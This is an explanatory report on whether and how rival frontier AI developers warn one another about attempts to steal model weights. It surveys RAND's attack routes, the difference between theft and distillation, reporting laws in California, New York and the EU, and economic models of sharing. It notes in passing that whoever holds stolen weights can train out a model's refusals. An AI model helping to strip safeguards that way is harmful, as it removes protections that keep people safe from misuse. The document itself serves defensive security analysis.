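# Threat sharing among rival frontier AI developers about attacks on model weights

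## Model weights, the people who try to steal them, and what a warning is

Threat sharing is the practice of organisations telling one another about attacks on their computer systems, so that the others can look for the same attacker. Hospitals and software companies have done it for years. It is new among developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, and the companies that would have to warn each other, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are direct competitors. Model weights are files that rank among each company's most valuable secrets. A threat actor (the person, group or state behind an attack) who wants one company's weights has good reason to want its competitors' as well. A company that discovers such an intruder therefore has to decide whether to tell its peer labs (the other frontier developers), and if so, what to tell them and how.

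### Why one copy is enough

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of them until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who loads the finished weights onto suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, is the standard public study of how to protect model weights. It argues for concentrating on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, including the data, the computing time and the improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On those figures, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more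 than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices are old, but a thief still avoids the training bill and pays only to run the model. Apart from hardware, the thief needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and a skilled person may be able to infer that from the weights.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data, here weights, out of the developer's systems. The original stays in place, so a developer that does not watch its outgoing traffic may never learn of the theft. If it does learn, it cannot delete the copy from somebody else's computers, and its usual controls (monitoring, usage limits, closing an account) run only on its own servers. The stolen model keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but whoever holds the weights can train them out. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*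 (2026), the New York University professor Justin Cappos called safeguards on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, "effectively meaningless". The same would apply to a stolen model, except that the thief might keep it secret. Courts can still punish a thief, and any model loses value as better ones appear.

Size is the defender's one physical advantage. Frontier models fill terabytes, which RAND noted makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. An intruder has to find the weights, gain read access and then move terabytes of data unnoticed. This can take a while, and a warning that reaches a peer lab during that time can still save its weights.

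### Copying, distilling and misusing

Public debate often confuses exfiltration with two other things people do to AI models. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation copies capabilities through queries and takes no weights, so the distiller still has to train its own model, and the result is an imitation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (2026) explained that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They object when a competitor distils their models, often through fraudulent accounts.

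The other is misuse of an account, in which someone uses the model for a harmful purpose through their own login or a hijacked one. CBS News gave the example of people who used Anthropic's model Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them, which it could do only because the weights had never left its control.

Politicians have not carefully distinguished weight theft from distillation. When two US senators introduced an antitrust bill for AI security in July 2026, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) listed "theft, distillation, weaponization, or misuse" as a single item among the dangers. In a joint report published that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted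 from American models", where "extracted" could mean either copying weights or distilling a model. The best-documented events of 2026 are distillation campaigns, which are not evidence that anyone has taken weights. Three US security agencies warned about these campaigns in September (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

A warning needs to distinguish exfiltration from distillation because the two leave traces in different places. Distillation shows up in customer accounts, payments and patterns of queries, while exfiltration shows up in the logs of internal machines, which different people read. A peer lab that looks in the wrong place will find nothing. For other purposes, there is a reasonable argument for grouping the two. RAND included distillation in its list of attacks because it was studying the "theft, copying, or mimicry"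 of weights, and a good enough imitation does much of the commercial damage of a copy.

### How an attacker gets to the weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Its researchers drew on published work and on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They included a method if there was public evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack. Without such evidence, they included it if several experts testified to its use or most of those who commented thought it likely to emerge. The experts then scored each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, up to the best-resourced states.

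Much of the list is ordinary hacking from outside. An attacker exploits a software flaw to run code on a company machine, steals a password, or breaks the system that controls access. Sometimes an attacker can avoid the defences, for instance by finding a second copy of the weights on a less protected server. The experts mostly agreed about these methods.

They also broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. Attackers can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get their own candidate hired. Anthropic described much the same people in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), it listed states and state-sponsored groups, insiders with access to its systems, applicants using a false identity, and employees whom outsiders pressure into handing over sensitive data.

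Attackers can also reach a frontier developer indirectly, through its suppliers. The developer relies on other companies' software, hardware and cloud services, and a weakness in any of them may expose it to attack. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *AI #192* (2026) that red teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, had got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace messaging service, through vulnerabilities at third parties. He did not suggest that they came near any weights. He added that OpenAI also does much of its work on Slack. Supplier weaknesses matter to peer labs because the labs buy from many of the same companies, so a vulnerability that an attacker finds at one lab may already exist at another.

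Physical access is the last of the main routes. It ranges from an armed break-in to plugging in a doctored USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Such a cable cost $180 at the time of RAND's study. The experts were much less sure about exotic methods, such as reconstructing secrets from the signals hardware gives off. RAND rated eight of the 38 methods as probably infeasible for all but the two most capable classes of attacker.

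RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published two years later, applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI models and counts 44 ways to steal it. RAND considers know-how harder to protect than weights, which sit in one digital object that a company can lock away. Know-how is spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. An intruder at a frontier lab may well be after both weights and know-how.

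The 2024 list of methods has held up better than the scores beside it. The researchers said that the scores described feasibility at the time and might change substantially, and attackers now have AI tools. In November 2026 Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relayed a report linking ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework, to a breach of an unclassified US intelligence network. If tools like that spread, attackers with modest resources could carry out some of the attacks that the experts had judged feasible only for states.

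### What is publicly known about stolen weights

As of December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of one of its leading closed models, and attempts are also poorly documented.

RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its notes point to a language model from Meta that appeared online in March 2023, and to a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. These cases are good evidence that a leak cannot be reversed, but they are weak evidence about break-ins, because both models seem to have leaked through people to whom the company had given access.

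In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. His request suggests that even he lacked a full record of such attempts. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Alper's Reuters report on the letters, says that few cases are known of malicious actors stealing weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation. The companies did not immediately reply to her questions.

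Developers do disclose how much the possibility worries them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors it had put off the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* (2026) added that the company might halt development again if it found its security inadequate. A month is a long time in this industry, so Anthropic evidently takes the threat seriously, though the delay does not show that anyone had attacked.

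In recent months, the closest case to a theft of model weights was at Fireworks AI, a supplier that hosts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026 the company disclosed that hackers had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, the intruders gained access in some cases to datasets and partly built models. On 24 October someone also broke into an outside cloud provider that houses Fireworks' servers. Neither breach is a confirmed theft of frontier weights, but attackers did reach unfinished models through a company that many others depend on.

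The lack of publicly known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most intruders of that class stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A company that does find one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. This secrecy is a reason for caution about the public record, but it doesn't show that a theft has happened. Arguments based on actual events therefore have to use related kinds of attack.

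### Sharing, reporting and responding

Suppose that a lab does catch an intruder and picks up the phone to a competitor. What kind of act is that? The most useful vocabulary comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and which has run an information-sharing agreement among them since March 2025. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separated three activities that people tend to treat as one:

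| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
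| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Reporting means giving formal notice to an authority, usually because a law or an order requires it, so warning a rival company is not reporting. A lab may also have to report the same intrusion to the government, but that is a separate message. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also advised against any design in which sharing accidentally triggers a reporting duty, because companies would then share less.

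A warning to a peer lab has features of both information sharing and incident response. Like information sharing, it is voluntary, passes between developers, and is meant to prevent a second theft. But the Frontier Model Forum describes sharing as generally proactive, done ahead of future risks and not in answer to a particular event. The lab in this case is calling because of what it found on its servers that night, so the timing fits incident response. The recipient may fit it too, because the Forum counts "affected parties" among those who take part in a response, and a peer lab with the same intruder in its network is plainly affected. If the peer has watched the same attacker for a month, it may also know which other machines the first lab should check.

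Such a warning can therefore be both threat sharing and incident response. A security team that treats it only as sharing may save it for the next scheduled exchange, by which time the weights could have been stolen. If the team thinks only of its own response, it may never consider warning the competitor, because its usual contacts in an incident are lawyers, forensic consultants and perhaps the government.

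### Indicators of compromise

Much of a warning is technical. An indicator of compromise is a trace of an intrusion that others can search for, such as a malicious address, a file fingerprint or a login pattern.

In an invented example, a lab notices a program called "gpu-healthcheck" on one of its storage servers and cannot find anyone who installed it. Every night at 03:40, the program logs in with the backup system's account and sends five gigabytes to a rented server abroad. At that pace, a two-terabyte model would take 400 nights. The lab records the rented server's internet address, the backup account's unusual 03:40 logins and the program's fingerprint, a short string that software computes from a file's contents and that in practice matches no other file. A peer lab can search its own records for all three within hours, without learning from them which model was on the server, how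 the first lab built it or when it will go on sale.

A match is strong evidence that the same attacker has visited. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker can rent another server or alter the program before the next attack. Hackaday described a case from November 2026 in which an attacker used the cloud service of the router maker GL.iNet to install malware on some of its customers' devices. The company told customers to look for a process running under one particular command, but users on its forums soon warned that this check might miss other backdoors. One consultancy checked the routers it manages and found a backdoor on 49 of them, but it was an older one unrelated to the attack.

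## Does a rival lab need to be told?

An attacked lab can compile a list of indicators in an afternoon, but it is harder to say whether its competitors need that list or any other news of the theft. Supporters of warnings between labs often treat peer labs as downstream defenders, meaning anyone who has to protect themselves or others against what a thief does with a stolen model. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI took this view when the Schiff–Banks antitrust bill appeared in July 2026. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), Gandhi argued that the worst threats, such as a foreign adversary stealing a frontier model, "won't be contained to a single company".

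Not every rival lab necessarily needs to be told about an attack on another lab's model weights. A good test is whether the rival would do anything differently once it knew. If it wouldn't, the warning protects nobody and only spreads bad news about the victim.

### The intruder's next target

The most obvious reason to tell a peer lab is that it may be the next victim. Someone who has worked out how to get into one lab has done much of the work of getting into another, because the labs share suppliers, rent computers from the same clouds and recruit from the same small pool of engineers. After a warning, a peer could search its logs for traces of the intruder, change any passwords that a compromised supplier holds, and recheck recent applicants. If one lab turns away a spy for using a false identity, the spy can apply to another lab a week later, and only the first lab knows that the name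 is false.

There is no well-documented public case of one intruder trying to steal weights from several labs. The nearest evidence comes from distillation. The US agencies that issued the September warning accused six China-based firms of campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which belong to four different developers, eSecurity Planet reported. People who want frontier capabilities evidently target more than one developer. But this could be less common among weight thieves, because a distiller can easily open accounts with a second provider, while breaking into a second company may take months.

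Models age quickly, so a thief who already has one frontier model may still want a newer one, although it may also have little need of another. Anthropic alleged that the largest of three distillation campaigns against it switched to new versions of Anthropic's models within 24 hours of their release, according to DQ Channels' *Anthropic flags industrial scale distillation attacks*. An attacker that eager for the newest model has a reason to target whichever lab releases next.

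If the intruder came in through a supplier, the supplier can warn its customers, since it has the full list of them. The victim can reasonably leave the warning to the supplier if the supplier knows about the breach and acts quickly. In most other cases, the victim may be the only one able to warn anybody.

Peer labs differ from most other organisations, such as banks, because they have frontier weights to lose. Companies that host models for others, like Fireworks AI, face the same risk because they hold valuable weights, even if they didn't train them.

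### Attacks run with the stolen model

A thief could also use the stolen model to attack others, including peer labs. A lab that knew about the theft would patch its software faster, watch its networks more closely and perhaps use its own models to look for flaws before the attacker finds them. A bank would do much the same. Peer labs are probably better placed than most banks, because their security teams are used to sophisticated attackers. They also have frontier models of their own, which most hospitals lack. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to those of their attackers, CBS News reported.

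This does make peer labs useful to other defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in to its servers in 2026, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models blocked its attempts at reverse engineering, and it used open-weight models to help. A peer lab that was told a dangerous model was loose could open its own model to defenders it had vetted, which could indirectly help a hospital. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a precedent in which Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its model Mythos 5 hazardous enough to slow its release, and gave cyber defenders controlled access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing.

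Attackers may learn things from a stolen model that also help them weaken the safeguards on other developers' models, so a rival that knows of the theft has a reason to retest its own safeguards.

### Clouds and the search for the copy

Someone who steals a frontier model needs hardware to run it. A state may own enough, but other thieves would probably have to rent it, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the biggest clouds. A cloud provider that knew what to look for could check whether a customer had recently rented suitable machines under a name that might be false, or whether files in its storage matched the stolen ones. It could then close the account and preserve the evidence. The victim can't do any of this on another company's computers.

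The search would be difficult. Twenty-five AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a two-terabyte model, a small order for a large cloud provider. A file's fingerprint changes completely if the thief alters a single number in it. Customers may encrypt what they store, and they do not expect their provider to look through it. There is little public evidence that a cloud provider could identify a stolen model in practice.

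Distillation again offers the closest comparison. Anthropic traced the campaigns against it by correlating internet addresses, metadata and infrastructure indicators, and with confirmations from industry partners, DQ Channels reported. In one case, a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic concluded that the problem needed "rapid, coordinated action" from industry and policymakers, according to Computer Weekly. Other companies can therefore help identify an attacker, but a campaign of 16 million exchanges is much easier to notice than one copied model running on 25 chips.

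A company can search because it runs a cloud, whether or not it also develops models. A lab that only rents computers has little to search, while a cloud company without a frontier model may be able to help as much as Google. The victim should therefore contact the provider's security team, which doesn't need to tell colleagues building a competing model. If the victim keeps its weights in that provider's cloud, the call is more urgent, because the intruder may have passed through the provider's machines and the provider's logs may show how.

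### The case against telling peers first

There is a decent case for telling peer labs something, but a much weaker one for telling them everything or telling them before anyone else.

One risk of warning a rival lab is that it could gain from the victim's trouble, for example by mentioning the theft to a customer who is choosing between the two companies. A warning to a hospital does not carry this risk because hospitals do not sell AI models.

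News of a theft might also push peer labs to release models faster. A lab that believes a hostile state now has a model as good as its own may see less reason to hold back its next one, and may cut testing short. This is speculation, since no such theft has become public. The news could instead slow labs down, as worry about theft did when Anthropic delayed a training run by a month. The Schiff–Banks bill might restrain a race by letting companies coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models for security reasons, but Congress has not passed it. For now, a victim has good reason not to tell competitors that a theft succeeded when they only need to know about the intruder.

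Hospitals, utilities and governments may have a stronger claim to early notice of a stolen model than a wealthy technology company does. Hospitals and utilities could suffer most, because they run old equipment that they cannot patch overnight, and an attack on them can kill. Governments have to organise the response. Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, through which the health sector shares information about threats, said that the bill's benefits "extend far beyond AI tech companies", according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff. She was arguing that removing legal barriers to sharing among AI companies also protects hospitals. Hospitals benefit, however, only if somebody passes the warning on beyond the Forum's six members.

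The best practical argument for starting with peer labs is secrecy. A handful of companies might keep a warning quiet for a week while investigators watch the intruder, but several thousand hospitals could not.

### Three different notices

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "telling the peer labs" as a single act. The victim could send at least three notices, and each has a different purpose:

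- **"You may be next"** is a warning about an intruder, with traces to search for.
- **"A model with these capabilities is loose"** is a warning about the attacks that the stolen model makes possible.
- **"Help us find it"** is a request to look for the copy.

To see who needs which, take the invented lab from earlier, where a program called "gpu-healthcheck" was sending five gigabytes of a two-terabyte model abroad every night. Suppose that the staff discover it only after night 400, when it has sent the whole model, and that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help.

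Every company that holds frontier weights needs a warning within hours that it may be next. The same attacker may be only 150 nights into copying another lab's model, with 750 gigabytes taken and 1,250 left. The attacker copies slowly to stay hidden. Once the first lab shuts the program down, the attacker knows that someone has noticed, and may rush to take the rest of the second lab's model or move to a new server, which would make the old address useless as an indicator. The victim should therefore send the warning before it blocks the intruder, or at the same moment, as long as delaying the block does not put more of its own data at risk.

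This notice needs little detail, because the three indicators the first lab recorded are enough to start a search. They do not show whether the theft succeeded, so the notice gives a peer little commercial advantage and little reason to speed up a release. Some of the indicators may turn out to be wrong, but the peer loses only an evening's work to a false alarm.

A false alarm about a stolen model would waste much more effort, because thousands of organisations might start emergency repairs for nothing. The victim should first confirm what left its network, which could take a few days, but it should not wait for a complete investigation before warning others. The thief also needs time to find hardware, get the model running and train out its refusals, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

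Governments should hear about the stolen model first, in confidence and even before the victim is certain, because they can alert hospitals and power companies through existing channels. Hersman noted that these channels are more developed for cyberattacks than for biological threats, at least for unclassified information, so warnings about a cyber-capable model are easier to pass on. The makers of software the model is likely to attack also need early notice, since they have to write the patches. These recipients need to know what the model can do, for example that it finds unknown flaws in a common operating system within hours, but not how the thief got in.

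Peer labs can receive the same description at the same time as other defenders. A peer should receive it earlier if the government or the victim wants its help, for instance in giving hospitals' security staff access to a model of similar strength. Early preparation matters because no official can order a stolen copy offline. The US government could do this with Mythos 5 and a related model, which it ordered offline for 18 days in June 2026 over a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards.

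A "help us find it" notice should go to the fewest people, mainly law enforcement and the security teams of large cloud providers. They need it as soon as the victim has reason to think a usable copy exists, ideally before the thief starts running the copy. They also need the most detail, including the model's size, the fingerprints of its files and the hardware that suits it. A competitor could learn from those details how the lab builds its models, so at cloud providers the victim should share them only with named staff outside the AI division. A peer lab without a cloud can do little with this notice unless its investigators happen to come across the copy for sale.

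Peer labs therefore have a strong claim to be told about the intruder. But a "downstream defender" is one who defends against the stolen model itself, and in that role a peer lab has no stronger claim than a bank.

### What laws and company policies require

California, New York and the EU all have rules on incidents at frontier AI developers, under which the developer reports to an authority rather than to rival labs.

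California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft might also lead to a report later, for example if the stolen model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused more than a billion dollars of damage, but by then it would be largely too late to warn anyone.

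New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition. An earlier version was broader and covered any theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed changes with the legislature and signed them in March 2026. The changes brought the act into line with California's law, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explained, but New York kept a much shorter deadline.

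The EU sets a lower threshold for reporting. Under recital 115 of its AI Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), developers of the most capable general-purpose models should report serious incidents to the European Commission and national authorities. The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signatories must report the exfiltration of weights even if it injures no one, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

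A bill in the US Senate would also lower the threshold, but only for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it as S. 5601 in September 2026 (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

| Rule | When stolen weights count | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice |
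| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
| EU code of practice | Any exfiltration, or reasonable suspicion of it | Five days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| S. 5601 (proposed) | Known or suspected theft from a covered contractor | 72 hours if there is an acute national security risk | The US Defense Department |

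None of these rules requires a developer to notify a rival lab. New York can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, but these penalties do not apply to a failure to tell competitors.

An authority could in principle pass the news on to other companies, but the state laws do not set up a way to do this. California's officials may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets the state's office forward them to "other governmental entities". California will also publish yearly summaries from 2027, and New York from 2028. These will not be useful as warnings, because they will be anonymous and omit anything that could compromise a developer's security.

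The EU code leaves slightly more room for warning rivals. A signatory's first report must include any action it recommends the AI Office take in response, so a victim could ask the Office to alert others. The code also lists serious incidents involving "similar models" among the possible grounds for a signatory to reassess its own safety framework. Signatories may therefore need to act on news of one another's incidents, but the code gives them no right to receive it. They meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, but the European Commission describes its purpose as helping signatories apply the code consistently.

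The labs' own safety frameworks add little. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Every policy promised to protect weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves, which is about preventing theft rather than disclosing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) compared what the labs had promised to tell outsiders. Anthropic had undertaken to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than a set level. Google DeepMind aimed to inform government authorities, and possibly other organisations, if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed serious risks that the company had not mitigated. Both promises depended on what a model could do, so a theft would not have triggered either. Labs revise these documents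 often, so later versions may differ.

The closest thing to a commitment between the labs is the Forum's information-sharing agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes it as a way to "facilitate" the exchange of information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is different from requiring it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use the Forum to share information about distillation, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. If the lab in the invented case had signed the EU code, it would have five days to tell the AI Office about its stolen model, but it would not have to tell its competitor. By the end of those five days, the intruder at the competitor would be on night 155.

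## Does warning a rival pay?

No law or agreement forces a lab to warn its competitors about an intruder, so each lab has to judge whether a warning is in its own interest. Economists studied a similar question in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to share information about computer break-ins. They mostly concluded that companies left to themselves share too little, even when all of them would gain if everyone shared. Their models describe companies in general, and some of the assumptions are a poor fit for a handful of AI labs racing each other.

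### A single warning

In a hypothetical case, lab A finds an intruder and has good reason to think the intruder is also after lab B. If A says nothing, B has a 0.30 chance of losing its weights. If A warns B, the chance falls to 0.10. A theft would cost B 100 units of money, so the warning is worth 20 units to B on average.

Whether A gains depends on three other amounts:

- *s* is the harm that a theft at B would do to A, for example through attacks run with the stolen model or a public backlash against every AI developer.
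- *g* is A's competitive gain from a theft at B, perhaps because B loses customers or has to delay its next release.
- *c* is what the warning itself costs A, including staff time and the risk of embarrassment.

The warning lowers the chance of a theft by 0.20, so A avoids that share of the harm and gives up the same share of the competitive gain. If A and B will never deal with each other again, A benefits from warning only if

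0.20(*s* − *g*) > *c*

| Situation | *s* | *g* | *c* | Result for A | Result for B | Both labs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft at B mostly hurts A | 30 | 10 | 2 | +2 | +20 | +22 |
| Theft at B mostly helps A | 10 | 15 | 2 | −3 | +20 | +17 |

If the wider harm is 30, A sends the warning out of self-interest. If the wider harm is 10 and the competitive gain is 15, A loses 1 by protecting its rival and another 2 by sending the warning, so it keeps quiet, even though the warning would have left the two labs 17 better off in total.

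The wider harm is the hardest of these amounts to estimate, and it may matter most. With a competitive gain of 15 and a cost of 2, A warns if it estimates the harm at more than 25. A lab that believes what it has said publicly about the dangers of frontier models should probably estimate it to be much higher.

B could in principle pay for the warning, since any price between 3 and 20 would leave both labs better off. But B can't tell what a warning is worth until it has heard it, and by then it has no need to pay. Offering to sell a competitor information about an intruder in its systems would also look a lot like extortion.

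### Free-riding

Companies may share too little even if they gain nothing from each other's misfortunes. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. Each firm's spending can lower the other's risk of a breach, but only to the extent that the firm shares what it has learned.

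In the paper's first case, an outside body can make both firms share at no cost. Each firm's security spending plus expected losses then falls, but the firms do not necessarily become safer, because each can spend less on security. In one numerical example, a firm with 100 at stake cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares. Its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%, but the saving outweighs the extra expected loss.

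When Gordon and colleagues let each firm decide how much to share, the only stable outcome was that neither shared anything. When one firm shares more, its partner can spend less on security. The partner then learns less and has less to share in return. Each firm does better by free-riding, keeping its own knowledge while hoping to receive the other's.

This reasoning applies better to a continuing exchange of defensive techniques than to an urgent warning. A lab that receives a tested method for guarding its storage servers may well cancel its own project to develop one, but hearing of an intruder will probably lead it to spend more on security that week, because it has to search its logs. Free-riding could still weaken warnings over several years if a lab cut back its own monitoring and relied on its competitors to notice attackers.

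The model also overstates labs' incentive to share. Gordon and colleagues deliberately assumed that a breach at one firm does not raise the other's profits, and they acknowledged that such a gain would by itself give a firm some reason not to share. That gain, *g* in the invented example, is unlikely to be zero among a few companies that sell similar products.

One remedy they proposed is to charge each member of a sharing group for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed amount. Each member then has a reason to keep everybody's losses down. If A had to pay for B's loss of 100, warning B would be worth 17 to A, the same as it is worth to the two labs together. But somebody would have to verify the losses and work out how much a warning would have reduced them. Labs would also have to agree on the price of a stolen model and pay when a competitor was robbed, so it is hard to imagine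 any of them signing up.

### Rivals who compete on price

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that fiercer competitors can end up sharing more security information. In their model, two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then they set their prices.

A firm that shares may lose customers if news of its breaches leaks, but it also benefits through its competitor. When firm A shares, customers trust firm B more because B can now protect itself better. B can then raise its price, which lets A raise its own with less fear of losing customers to B. This benefit is largest when the products are close substitutes, because price cuts hurt firms most in those markets. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore found more sharing in more competitive industries. They also found more sharing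 among larger firms, which earn the benefit on more sales.

The result depends on customers valuing the exchange, because the firms share nothing if sharing does not raise demand for the other firm's product. Customers don't see a confidential warning about an intruder, so it can hardly make them trust B more, although public membership of a body like the Frontier Model Forum might. Customers may also care less about a lab's stolen weights than about their own stolen data. Labs also compete on more than price. If a warning helps B avoid a theft that would have delayed its next model by a month, A loses the extra month's lead it would have gained, and higher prices may not make up for it.

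Two other findings from Gal-Or and Ghose may apply to AI labs. They compared firms acting alone with an association that maximises the whole industry's profits, and with a planner who also counts the benefit to customers. The firms acting alone shared least and the planner shared most. Those results depend on the same customer benefit, but the reason for the ranking is more general. A firm ignores most of the good it does to others. The gap between what firms share and what a planner would share is probably wider for stolen weights, because a theft can also harm hospitals and other organisations that buy nothing from either lab.

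In the model, both firms also share more, and earn more, if one commits before the other decides. A lab could try this by promising to warn its peers without waiting for them to promise the same. The promise would work only if it made the others more willing to share, which is less certain among labs than in the model.

### When one firm's security depends on another's

An attack on one company can also spread to others, which affects whether warning a rival is worthwhile. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airlines as its main example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline, so screening is worth less to an airline if the others don't screen.

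In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, an explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 0.2 chance of an explosion from its own passengers' bags and a 0.1 chance of passing a bomb to the other airline.

If the other airline screens, screening saves 200 in expected losses, which is more than its cost of 185. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 180, because a transferred bag could still destroy the plane. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen, at a cost of 185 each, or for neither to screen, with expected losses of 280 each. This holds for any screening cost between 180 and 200.

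The airline case differs from the invented one, in which A loses 3 by warning and so prefers silence whatever B would do in its place. Each airline is willing to act if it expects the other to act too, so they mainly need a way to coordinate. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that an industry association could provide one, for example by requiring its members to screen all bags. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), Heal and Kunreuther later worked out the smallest group of participants whose change of behaviour would lead everyone else to change too. If frontier labs face a similar problem, agreement between two or three of them might be enough to start with.

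AI labs share suppliers, so they face a problem partly similar to that of airlines that exchange baggage. An intruder whom A has expelled may return through a supplier that B has failed to secure. In that case A gains directly from B's defences, which makes *s* larger. B also learns from a warning that A is acting, so it can expect its own clean-up to last. But the airline model concerns spending on protection, and it doesn't include the competitive gain that might make A want B to fail.

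Burglary is sometimes the better comparison. Kunreuther and Heal noted that a visible alarm on one house sends the burglar to the neighbours. If a burglar picks one of six houses at random, the first alarm raises the risk for each of the other five from one in six to one in five. A lab that throws out an intruder may raise the risk to its peers in the same way. Any added risk falls on the peers, who then need the lab's warning more than they did before.

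### The next intruder

Two frontier labs will probably face more than one intruder. Suppose incidents like the one in which A loses 3 by warning and B gains 20 keep happening, and each lab is equally likely to be hit first. If both always warn, each loses 3 in half the incidents and gains 20 in the other half, an average gain of 8.5 per incident.

A now has something to lose by keeping quiet. Suppose B responds to A's silence by never warning A again. A can believe B would do this, because warning A would cost B money if B got nothing in return. Silence then saves A 3 today but costs it an average of 8.5 at every later incident.

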